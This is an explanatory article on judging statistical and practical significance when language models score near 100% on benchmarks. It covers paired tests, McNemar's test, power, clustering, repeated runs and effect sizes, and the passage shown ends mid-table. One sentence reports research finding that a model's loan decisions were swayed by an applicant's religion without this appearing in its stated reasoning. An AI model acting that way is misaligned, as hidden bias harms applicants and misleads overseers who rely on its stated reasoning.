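# Statistical and practical significance when models score near the ceiling

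## What is the difference between a statistically significant gap and one that matters?

A difference is statistically significant when chance would rarely produce one that large between two things that are actually equal. It is practically significant when it is large enough to change a decision or someone's outcome. A tiny difference can be statistically significant even when a large one is not.

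Developers and outside testers compare AI language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. On some benchmarks the leading models get nearly everything right, and the gaps between them have shrunk to fractions of a percentage point. Readers then have to decide whether such a small lead is real and, if it is, whether it matters. Published results often don't help with either question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) observes that the industry customarily prints the highest score in bold, without necessarily testing whether the lead could be noise.

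### Two models and 50,000 questions

In an invented example, models A and B answer the same 50,000 questions, and every answer is either right or wrong. Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, is 98.0% for A and 98.2% for B. The error rate, the share it gets wrong, is 2.0% for A (1,000 errors) and 1.8% for B (900 errors). The absolute difference between the two accuracies is 0.2 percentage points.

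These totals hide which questions each model misses. A two-by-two table brings that out:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 48,800 | 200 | 49,000 |
| **A wrong** | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 49,100 | 900 | 50,000 |

The two models are both right or both wrong on 49,500 questions. The other 500 are discordant, meaning one model gets them right and the other gets them wrong. B gets 300 of these right and A gets 200, which accounts for B's whole lead. If a tester publishes only the two accuracies, readers can't tell how many questions were discordant. Scores of 98.0% and 98.2% are consistent with as few as 100 discordant questions or as many as 1,900.

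### How far to trust a score

Those 50,000 questions are useful mainly as a sample for estimating how the models would do on all the similar questions somebody might ask. Miller makes this assumption explicit by treating the questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. Another draw would have given A a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much scores would typically vary from draw to draw. For right-or-wrong answers it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. For A that is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 50,000), or 0.063 percentage points, and for B it is 0.059.

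A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range of true values reasonably compatible with the measured one. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which gives 97.88% to 98.12% for A and 98.08% to 98.32% for B. The "95%" describes the method rather than any single interval. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value if all the assumptions behind them hold.

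B's lead over A is statistically significant even though their two intervals overlap a little. Greenland and colleagues include inferring a tie from such overlap in their list of 25 common misreadings. The right test is whether an interval for the difference itself excludes zero. A and B answered the same questions and largely failed on the same ones, so an unlucky draw of hard questions would lower both scores together and leave the gap much the same. Miller therefore recommends computing the difference question by question. This gives a standard error of only 0.045 points and a 95% interval for B's lead of 0.11 to 0.29 points, well above zero.

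All of this assumes that the questions are a random draw, and in real benchmarks they often aren't. Some benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, so a model that misreads the passage gets the whole group wrong. Miller found that on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark of this type, the standard error was about three times larger when the calculation accounted for the grouping. If the difference between A and B needed the same correction, its interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.47 points, and B's lead would no longer be significant.

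It can also be unclear which kind of accuracy the interval describes. *New Report*, the US standards agency NIST's February 2026 summary of work on evaluation statistics, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose models A and B are each consistent, always giving the same answer when asked the same question again. Then B gets exactly 100 more of these 50,000 questions right, and the only uncertainty is about how the models compare on questions outside the set.

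### What a p-value leaves out

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that A and B are equally good. The p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis and the test's other assumptions, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant questions, gives a p-value of about 0.00001 for A and B. If the models were equally good, the 500 discordant questions would split at least as unevenly as 300 to 200 in about one in 100,000 such benchmarks. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less.

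A p-value is calculated by assuming that the models are equally good. A p-value of 0.00001 therefore doesn't mean there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that they are, though many people read it that way. Jacob Cohen's *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)* shows how different the two probabilities can be, using an imagined screening test for schizophrenia, which affects about 2% of adults. The test detects 95% of cases and correctly clears 97% of healthy people. A healthy person has only a 3% chance of a positive result, so a positive result is "significant" evidence against health. Yet of the roughly 50 people in 1,000 who test positive, 30 are healthy, because healthy people are so much more common. Cohen also cited a 1986 study by Michael Oakes in which 68 of 70 academic psychologists made this mistake in interpreting p-values.

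The other omission, the size of the gap, bears more directly on rankings. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) sets out six principles from the American Statistical Association, the fifth of which is that a p-value does not measure "the size of an effect or the importance of a result". Any effect, however tiny, can yield a small p-value if the sample is large enough, and a large effect can yield an unimpressive one if the sample is small. If the invented benchmark had only 500 questions and every proportion stayed the same, the 300-to-200 split would become 3 to 2, which is no evidence of a real difference, even though the gap would still be 0.2 points. This supports the association's third principle, that a business or policy decision should not rest only on whether p falls below a threshold.

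### An old distinction

Psychologists were arguing about this a century before language models were ranked. Boring (1919), in *Mathematical vs. Scientific Significance*, described a researcher who gives a mental test to a group of men and a group of women, computes odds of 99 in 100 that the men will do better, and still believes the difference is not "truly significant". Boring thought the researcher could well be right, mainly because the formulas describe the samples, and samples of people seldom represent the larger group faithfully. A difference may therefore be significant on paper and still be smaller than the mismatch between sample and group. This concerned him more than whether the difference was too small to matter.

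Much the same worry applies to benchmarks. Whoever wrote or collected the 50,000 questions did not draw them at random from what a hospital's staff or a programmer will type. B may lead reliably on questions like the benchmark's but not on the ones these users ask. Adding more questions from the same source would not reveal this.

Cohen (1990), in *Things I Have Learned (So Far)*, pointed out that a null hypothesis of exactly no difference, taken literally, is always false in the real world, because two groups will differ at some decimal place. With a large enough sample, researchers will always reject it, so the rejection is no great discovery. Cohen later found that Joseph Berkson had made much the same point in 1938. As an illustration, Cohen used a newspaper report of a study of nearly 14,000 children that had found a "significant" link between height and scores on intelligence tests.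 He calculated that with that many children, a correlation of 0.0278 is enough for p < 0.001. If height caused intelligence at that rate, raising a child's IQ from 100 to 130 would take about 14 extra feet of growth. The real correlation turned out to be about 0.11, which would still require 3.5 feet.

Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020), in *NLPStatTest*, applied Cohen's point to language-processing software. Two systems almost never perform identically, and a large enough test set will make even a tiny gap between them statistically significant.

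Some defenders of significance tests do not accept that this is a defect. *In Praise of the Null Hypothesis Statistical Test*, a reply to Cohen, argues that there may be good reasons to give up the test but that "the null hypothesis is always false" is not one of them. *The Earth is Flat* (2019), a Replication Index blog post on Cohen's later article, calls that article a valuable record of Cohen's frustration but finds no valid criticism of the method in it. The defenders have a fair point. Even if everyone knows beforehand that A and B differ, nobody knows which is better, and the test can give strong evidence that it is B. Cohen's argument doesn't undermine that use, but it does mean that a significant result, by itself, supports a claim about direction and little else.

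### Near the ceiling

A score is near the ceiling when little room remains between it and the highest possible score, though there is no agreed cut-off. At 98.2%, the remaining room is 1.8 points, nine times B's lead. The ceiling effect is the loss of information as scores approach the maximum, and saturation is its extreme form. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from a network of nine countries and the European Union, calls evaluations "saturated" when they no longer usefully separate the high-scoring models. It warns that tests that are too easy are as useless for comparing models as tests that are too hard.

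The size of a gap is also harder to judge by eye near the ceiling. B leads A by only 0.2 points but makes 10% fewer errors. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, notes that a one-point gain at 95% accuracy removes a fifth of the errors, whereas the same gain at 75% is much less important.

The highest possible score may be below 100%. The noise ceiling is the score an error-free model would get given the mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong on 500 of the 50,000 questions, an error-free model would score 99.0%. A and B would then be 1.0 and 0.8 points below the noise ceiling, about half their distance from 100%, and a model that scored 99.5% would have to be reproducing some of the key's mistakes.

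### Four cases

A gap can be statistically significant, important, both, or neither. In the top row of this table, the result is always the original one, 1,000 errors against 900, and only the use of the models changes.

| | The gap matters | The gap does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant** | The model reads ten million forms a day and a clerk must fix each error; B saves 20,000 corrections daily. | The model drafts routine emails that a person checks anyway; B spoils two fewer drafts in every thousand. |
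| **Not significant** | On a test of only 200 questions, A makes 4 errors and B makes 1; a cut of three-quarters would be valuable if it were real. | On 50,000 questions, A makes 1,000 errors and B makes 990; the buyer would not switch models for less than half a point. |

Distinguishing the forms from the emails takes knowledge of the job, because no calculation on the 50,000 answers could do it. It also takes a judgment about the practical margin, the difference below which two models count as equally good for the purpose.

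Neither case in the bottom row is statistically significant, but they call for opposite responses. Greenland and colleagues warn against reading "not significant" as "small", since noise in a small study may hide even a large effect, and they advise looking at the confidence interval instead. On the 200-question test, p is 0.25 even if A also made B's single error, and a rough interval for B's lead runs from −0.2 to 3.2 points. B might be no better than A, or better by far more than the buyer needs, so it makes sense to test on more questions. On the large test, if the models again disagree on 500 questions, the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.11 points. Every value in it falls short of half a point, so the buyer can stop testing and choose on price.

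## Why do tiny gaps between very accurate models pass significance tests?

A small gap can be significant if its standard error is small enough, because the p-value depends on the test statistic z, which is the gap divided by its standard error. When two models are equally good, z falls more than 1.96 away from zero in only about 5% of draws, so 1.96 marks the usual threshold of p = 0.05. B's lead over A is 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.045 points, so z is about 4.5 and the p-value is about 0.00001.

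A tiny gap passes a significance test when its standard error is much smaller than the gap. This happens on benchmarks where models score near 100% because there are often many questions, scores vary little from question to question, and strong models tend to miss the same questions.

### Many questions

The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, n. If s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question difference between two models, the standard error of the gap is s/√n, and so

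z = gap × √n / s

If the gap and the proportions of A's and B's results stay the same, a hundred times as many questions make z ten times as large. Here z would be 0.45 on 500 questions, 1.4 on 5,000, 4.5 on 50,000 and 14 on 500,000. It would pass 1.96 at about 9,600 questions.

Models often score high on long benchmarks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that large benchmarks mostly consist of straightforward tasks, which many models have nearly mastered. Tests of specialised skills cost far more per question and tend to be short. The 510 labelled documents in CUAD, a benchmark on understanding contracts, cost an estimated $2 million. AIME, a mathematics competition also used to test models, has 15 questions.

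### Little variance

If each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0, a model with accuracy p has a mean score of p. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). It is largest at 50% accuracy, where it is 0.25. At A's 98.0% it is 0.0196, about a thirteenth as much, and at B's 98.2% it is 0.0177. A model that is right 98% of the time will therefore get much the same score on almost any set of similar questions, whereas the score of a model that is right half the time can change quite a lot depending on which questions are drawn.

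Suppose A and B had each answered a different random set of 50,000 questions. The variances of the two scores would add up, and the standard error of the gap would be √((0.0196 + 0.0177)/50,000), or 0.086 points. Then z is 2.3 and p is about 0.02, so B's lead is significant even in this cruder comparison. If the accuracies were 50.0% and 50.2% instead, the standard error would be 0.32 points and z only 0.6, so the same gap would not be significant.

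When accuracy p is almost 1, the variance p(1 − p) is almost equal to the error rate, so chance changes a model's number of errors by roughly the square root of that number. A's 1,000 errors would typically vary by about 32 from one draw of questions to another, and B's 900 by about 30. Given the number of errors, the number of questions hardly affects this variation.

### Shared failures

A and B answered the same questions, so a tester can estimate the variance more accurately by pairing their answers than by adding two variances. For each question, the difference D is 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise. D is 1 on 300 questions, −1 on 200 and 0 on the other 49,500, so its mean is 100/50,000 = 0.002, which is the gap. D² is 1 on the 500 questions where only one model is right and 0 elsewhere, so its mean is 500/50,000 = 0.01. The variance of D is the mean of D²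 minus the square of the mean of D, which is 0.01 − 0.002² = 0.009996.

In general, if c is the number of questions that only B gets right and b the number that only A gets right, the paired standard error is

√[(b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)²] / √n

For models A and B, the paired standard error is 0.045 points, a little over half the unpaired standard error of 0.086. This gives a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.29 points for the difference in accuracy.

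Miller writes the same variance as the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much their results rise and fall together. The covariance is positive when the models tend to get the same questions wrong, and pairing removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. The correlation between A's and B's results is 0.73. Miller asks developers to publish such correlations so that readers can calculate the paired standard error from the correlation and each model's standard error.

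Pairing reduces the standard error only when the models share more errors than they would by chance. High accuracy alone is not enough. Two models at 98.0% and 98.2% must both be right on at least 96.2% of the questions, but their small variances already reflect that. If A and B failed independently, they would share about 18 errors and disagree on about 1,860 questions, and the paired standard error would be 0.086 points, no smaller than the unpaired one. They actually share 700 errors and disagree on 500 questions.

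### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar introduced the test in 1947. It ignores questions that both models get right or both get wrong, because these give no evidence about which model is better. If A and B are equally good, each discordant question is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. B's wins in 500 tosses would then have a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of √500/2, or 11.2. B won 300, which is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. As a formula,

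z = (c − b) / √(b + c) = 100 / √500 = 4.47

and this z corresponds to the p-value of about 0.00001. Some programs print z² instead, which is 20 here, and compare it with 3.84, the square of 1.96. This z almost equals the gap divided by its paired standard error, because the second term under the root in that standard error is negligible when the gap is tiny.

When there are few discordant questions, the bell curve is a poor approximation, and a tester can use the exact version of the test instead. It adds up the coin-toss probabilities of every split at least as uneven as the observed one. On 500 questions, A and B would give a 3-to-2 split, for which p is 1 because every possible split of five tosses is at least that uneven.

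McNemar's formula doesn't include the models' accuracy or the length of the benchmark. If a tester added another 50,000 questions that both models answered correctly, accuracy would rise to 99.0% and 99.1% and the gap would shrink to 0.1 points. The discordant questions would still split 300 to 200, so p would still be about 0.00001.

### How many questions a gap needs

A test's power is the chance that it finds a real gap of a given size. If the true gap between A and B is 0.2 points, a benchmark of 9,600 questions has a power of only about 50%, because z would then average 1.96 and chance would push it below the threshold half the time. Testers usually plan for 80%, which requires an average z of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. Setting z to 2.80 and solving for the number of questions gives

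n = 2.80² × variance / gap²

where the variance is that of the difference on one question. The table applies this to a 0.2-point gap.

| Comparison | Variance | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| A and B on the same questions | 0.0100 | about 19,600 |
| A and B on separate questions | 0.0373 | about 73,000 for each model |
| Models near 50% on separate questions | 0.5 | about 980,000 for each model |

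High accuracy therefore cuts the required number of questions by a factor of 13, and pairing cuts it by nearly another factor of 4. In Miller's planning example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. The two models' scores on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the difference has a variance of 1/9. For models like those, detecting a gap of 0.2 points would take about 218,000 questions, eleven times as many as A and B need.

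If the benchmark already exists, a tester can solve the formula for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest gap that the test would find 80% of the time. For a paired comparison it is about 2.80 × √(d/n), where d is the share of discordant questions and n is the number of questions. For A and B, d is 1%, so the minimum detectable effect is 0.125 points on 50,000 questions and 1.25 points on 500. Two models that disagree on 1% of questions can be at most 1 point apart, so no possible gap between them would reliably be significant on a 500-question benchmark.

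*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) compares ways of choosing which frames of a long video a model sees before answering questions about it. On 200 questions, a typical size in that field, one pair of methods disagreed on 35, or 17.5%, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 8.3 points. Most published gains from better frame selection are between 1 and 5 points. Lin also drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the full set of 900. A 1.2-point gain measured on the full set changed sign in 35.8% of the subsets and was significant in only 2.8%. The models answered just under half of these questions correctly, so there was far more room for disagreement than near the ceiling. Where two methods disagreed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of the 200 questions, the minimum detectable effect fell to between 3.1 and 5.4 points.

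A test can still fail to separate near-identical systems. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items, and pairs of its five best systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of them. At a stricter threshold of p = 0.01, the smallest gap the benchmark can reliably detect is also 3.6 points, so one system would typically have to win practically every disagreement with another to be separated from it. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points. The benchmark gives no ranking for single languages, which have about 26 items each.

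Lin warns that a test can still detect gaps smaller than the minimum detectable effect, but less than 80% of the time.

### When only a few errors remain

The small variance that makes a long benchmark sensitive to tiny gaps also makes the textbook interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, unreliable when a model makes few or no errors. If a model answers all 500 questions correctly, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has zero width, as if the model were certain never to fail. With one, two or three errors, the interval extends past 100%.

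A better bound on the error rate after a perfect score comes from the chance of 500 right answers in a row, which is (1 − e)⁵⁰⁰ if the true error rate is e. This falls to 5% when e is 0.6%, so a perfect score would be quite unlikely at any higher error rate. For n questions the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It puts the model's true accuracy at 99.4% or more after a perfect score on 500 questions, but only at 94% or more on 50.

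The Wilson interval also works for imperfect scores. It contains every true accuracy that a significance test would not reject given the observed score, where the test calculates the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of from the score. For a perfect score, its lower end is n/(n + 1.96²), or 99.2% here. This is slightly lower than the rule of three's bound because the 95% Wilson interval allows a 2.5% risk on each side, while the rule of three allows 5% on one side.

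| Right answers out of 500 | Textbook 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 490 | 96.8% to 99.2% | 96.4% to 98.9% |
| 498 | 99.0% to 100.2% | 98.6% to 99.9% |
| 500 | 100% to 100% | 99.2% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues tested such intervals on tens of thousands of simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval came close to 95%, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all accuracies are equally likely and updates on the results. The paper recommends either of these two because they are as easy to compute as the textbook interval and no worse on large benchmarks. The 92.5% is an average over simulated models with accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the textbook interval does worse near the top. A model with a true accuracy of 98% will get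 a perfect score on 100 questions 13% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to a single point at 100% and misses the true value. For such a model, the textbook interval contains the true accuracy only about 87% of the time.

The same problem affects comparisons between two models. Suppose that on 500 questions B corrects four of A's errors and makes no new ones. The textbook 95% paired interval for B's lead runs from 0.02 to 1.58 points and excludes zero. But if the models were equally accurate, four disagreements would all favor the same model one time in eight, so the exact McNemar p-value is 0.125.

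If five discordant questions all favour one model, the exact two-sided p is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. With six, it is 0.031, so p can't fall below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant questions. A rival can beat a model that misses only five questions on at most those five, so the difference can't be significant even if the rival has a perfect score, whether the benchmark has 100 questions or 50,000.

Six disagreements that all favor the same side are only the minimum for significance. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether models treat groups of people fairly, gives the exact power for small numbers of disagreements. With six, the test reaches 80% power only if one side's true win rate is at least 96%. With twelve, that rate must be at least 87%. A 75-to-25 imbalance becomes detectable at about 30 disagreements, and a 60-to-40 imbalance like the one between A and B needs close to 200.

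The limit of six applies to the exact test, which is stricter than most other versions. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 situations with no true difference and 10 to 100 pairs in each. A test at the 0.05 level is meant to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of such cases. The exact test averaged 2.0%, so it misses some real differences that a less strict test could detect while keeping false alarms within 5%. The bell-curve version averaged 4.3% and slightly exceeded 5% in 29% of the situations. They favour the mid-p version as a compromise. It subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, and it averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

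Five discordant questions, all in one direction, are enough for significance under the mid-p version of the test (p = 0.031), and four are enough under the bell-curve version (p = 0.046). Whether a perfect rival significantly beats a model with five errors therefore depends on which version the tester ran. When so few errors remain, a benchmark report should name the version. For A and B, with 500 discordant questions, all versions of the test give the same verdict.

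### Related questions

Everything so far assumes that each question adds independent information, but questions about the same passage often don't. For these, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term to the variance for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when a model tends to do well on both or badly on both. If the results in a group always matched, the group would count as one question, and if they were unrelated, the correction would disappear.

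Real benchmarks lie between these extremes. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which presents each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. If clustering increased the standard error of B's lead over A by DROP's factor, the lead would no longer be significant (p = 0.14), and the 50,000 questions would give only about as much precision as 5,400 independent ones.

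Survey statisticians have a rule that sampling in groups of equal size multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well this rule predicts real test results. One benchmark was GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of school mathematics questions from templates. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, but in the second it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

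Resampling whole templates instead of single problems, which serves the same purpose as clustered standard errors, raised that figure to 85%. Ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ. Widening the interval using a correlation estimated beforehand on other questions raised it to between 93% and 98%.

The correction is not always large. Qiu also looked at SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real problems from 12 software projects. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, a much smaller increase than with the templates. In Lin's video benchmark, where three questions share each video, allowing for the grouping changed the standard deviation by no more than 2%. No single correction fits every benchmark, so the tester has to say which questions belong together and calculate the effect.

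### Repeated runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a task today and fail it tomorrow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this for coding agents, models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. They ran twelve combinations of model, tools and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The differences persisted at temperature 0, a setting that should in theory remove the randomness. In one case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens (words or fragments of words) and then diverged in wording. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched more widely and solved the task.

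These agents solved roughly 16% to 64% of the tasks, so the figures do not apply directly to models near the ceiling. The randomness also does not necessarily make p-values wrong. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers, and a single run's standard error already includes both, as long as chance affects each question independently. For 500 tasks at those success rates, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of 1.7 to 2.2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues observed standard deviations between runs of 0.7 to 1.8 points, which are no larger. Comparing two scores without proper error bars ignores this noise.

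The p-value is misleading when testers mishandle repeated runs. The best of ten runs scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The median standard deviation in that study was 1.5 points, so a developer who published only the best of ten runs would gain about 2.3 points from luck.

Counting repeated answers as if they were new questions does more damage. Suppose A and B each answer a 500-question benchmark 100 times and never change an answer. A single result of 3 discordant questions against 2 becomes 300 against 200 among 50,000 answer pairs, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.00001, although the evidence still comes from only five questions. Miller recommends averaging each model's scores on a question first, then computing the standard error across questions. Repeated answers then improve precision up to a limit. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one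 answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Only more questions can reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

### The test set-up

Some disturbances affect many questions in the same direction, and no standard error computed from the answers will reveal them. For example, in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which agents work at a computer's command line, and changed only the limits on computing resources such as memory. When the strictest limits were removed entirely, the score rose by 6 points (p < 0.01) and the share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

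Crashes explain only part of the rise. When Anthropic allowed three times the recommended resources, infrastructure failures dropped to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly (p = 0.40) because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points, because the extra resources let the agent use more demanding methods. On one statistical task, some models start by installing many standard libraries and, under tight limits, run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. Which of two models does better on such a task could therefore depend on the machine.

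On SWE-bench, five times the usual memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points in such agent tests until the developers have documented and matched their set-ups. Ordinary question-and-answer tests have much simpler set-ups, so less can go wrong, but near the ceiling even a small fault can account for a model's lead. If A's server had timed out on 100 questions that A would otherwise have answered correctly, that would explain all of B's lead. McNemar's test would still give p = 0.00001, because the difference in scores would be real, even though the servers caused it. Adding questions would make the problem worse, because the standard error would keep shrinking while the bias stayed the same.

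### Many comparisons

At a significance threshold of 0.05, about one in 20 comparisons of equally good models will show a significant gap by chance, and people who read rankings make many comparisons. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, testing every pair would produce about two significant gaps on average. Even with only 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one is 64%.

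The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.0011 for 45 pairs. The Holm procedure is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, then divides by one fewer comparison for each successive p-value, stopping when one fails. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applies the Holm procedure to a family of 40 paired comparisons, each with an exact McNemar test.

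Testing the same comparison repeatedly as results come in also raises the chance of a false alarm. A tester who checks p after each fifth of the questions and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will find a "significant" gap between equal models about 14% of the time. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for details in job, loan and university applications that sway a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasoning. Because they tested many candidate details on growing batches of applications, they divided the significance threshold by the number of candidates and made it much stricter for the early batches. One effect that passed these stricter thresholds was a 3.7-point higher approval rate for loan applicants who mentioned belonging to a minority religion, with p below 0.000001 on 2,500 applications.

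These corrections reduce power. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as stand-ins for human survey respondents, corrects for all 666 pairs, which lowers the threshold to 0.000075. With 100 observations, the minimum detectable effect rises from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. B's lead over A would still be significant, because its p-value is several times smaller than 0.000075. But a tester would need about 58,000 questions to detect a true gap of 0.2 points among 37 such models with 80% power, compared with 19,600 without the correction.

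## How should the size of a difference be reported?

A comparison of two nearly perfect models should report the absolute difference with its confidence interval, the relative error reduction, and the counts needed to calculate other measures. B's lead over A can be correctly described as 0.2 percentage points, 10% fewer errors, or a win on 60% of the questions where the models disagree. A developer who reports only one of these figures can easily mislead readers, because the choice largely determines how big the lead seems.

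Each of these figures is an effect size, a number that states how large a difference is rather than how surely it exists.

### One gap in seven measures

The absolute difference is the familiar 0.2 percentage points.

The relative error reduction is the net share of the weaker model's errors that the better model removes. B corrects 300 of A's 1,000 errors but makes 200 new ones, so its relative error reduction is (1,000 − 900)/1,000, or 10%. The percentage depends on which model is the baseline, and the same difference of 100 errors is 11% of B's total.

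Dividing 1 by the absolute difference gives the number of questions per extra right answer. For B that is 1/0.002, so B gets one more question right in every 500. The ends of the interval for the difference, 0.11 and 0.29 points, correspond to one extra right answer in about 890 questions and one in about 350.

The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers for each wrong one. A's odds are 49,000/1,000 = 49 and B's are 49,100/900 = 54.6. The odds ratio is 54.6/49, or 1.11.

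The ratio of discordant questions is 300/200, or 1.5. Some researchers also call this the odds ratio. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests how formatting rules, personas and urgent wording in a prompt affect the code that models write for the same 164 programming problems, and defines its "odds ratio" as one discordant count divided by the other. Statisticians accept both uses. The 1.11 compares the models' totals over the whole benchmark, while the 1.5 estimates how B's odds compare with A's on the same question, assuming that the ratio is constant across questions. Adding the 700 shared errors to each discordant count gives 1,000/900, which is almost exactly the smaller ratio. If a report gives an "odds ratio of 1.5" without specifying which kind, readers may take it for the benchmark-wide ratio and think B's lead is several times larger than it is.

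Cohen's h, which Jacob Cohen devised, compares two proportions after stretching the scale near 0% and 100%:

h = 2 arcsin√0.982 − 2 arcsin√0.980 = 0.015

Cohen's h stretches differences near 0% and 100% accuracy, so a given value of h is about equally easy to detect at any accuracy when the models answer separate sets of questions. For a small gap, h is roughly the gap divided by the standard deviation of a single answer, √(p(1 − p)). Here h is roughly 0.002/0.137, or 0.015.

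Cohen's g is the share of discordant questions that the better model answers correctly, minus one half. B answers 300 of the 500 correctly, so g is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. The toolkit by Zhu and colleagues includes Hedges' g, a different measure that corrects Cohen's d for small samples.

### Different denominators

All seven measures start from B's net gain of 100 questions, and their values differ mainly because they divide it by different numbers. The absolute difference divides it by all 50,000 questions, and the relative error reduction divides it by A's 1,000 errors. Dividing it by the 500 discordant questions gives 0.2, which is twice Cohen's g.

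Near 50% accuracy, it makes little difference whether a gap is reported as a share of questions or of errors, because the two figures differ only by a factor of two. Near the ceiling, errors are rare, and disagreements between the models can be rarer still. A gets one question in fifty wrong, so the gap as a share of its errors is fifty times the gap as a share of all questions. The table gives the relative measures for a constant gap of 0.2 points.

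| Accuracies | Relative error reduction | Odds ratio | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% and 50.2% | 0.4% | 1.01 | 0.004 |
| 90.0% and 90.2% | 2% | 1.02 | 0.007 |
| 98.0% and 98.2% | 10% | 1.11 | 0.015 |
| 99.7% and 99.9% | 67% | 3.01 | 0.046 |

Close to 100%, the odds ratio adds almost nothing to the relative error reduction. Both models get nearly the same number of questions right, so the ratio of their odds is practically the ratio of their error counts, 1,000/900. Its one advantage is that it gives the same answer whether successes or failures are counted. The ordinary relative figure depends on which is counted. B's accuracy is 0.2% higher than A's in relative terms (98.2/98.0 = 1.002), while its error rate is 10% lower, and an announcement could call either one a "relative improvement".

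For a fixed gap in accuracy, Cohen's h also grows towards the ceiling, but slowly. Cohen labelled an h of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so B's lead of 0.015 is about a fourteenth of a "small" effect. Even a perfect model would reach only 0.28 against A, and a model would have to make about 88 errors to A's 1,000 to reach 0.2. By these labels, a model that removed 90% of A's errors would not count as even a small improvement.

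### The same gap with a different overlap

Williams gives a different set of labels for Cohen's g: negligible below 0.05, small from 0.05 to 0.15, medium from 0.15 to 0.25, and large above that. B's lead is therefore "small" by g but far below "small" by h.

The value of g can also change while both scores stay the same. Suppose A misses 100 questions that B gets right, and B misses none that A gets right. A still makes 1,000 errors and B 900, but B is now right whenever the two disagree, so g is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, its highest possible value. At the other extreme, the models might share no errors.

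| | Original example | B makes no new errors | No shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B right | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Only A right | 200 | 0 | 900 |
| Both wrong | 700 | 900 | 0 |
| Absolute difference | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
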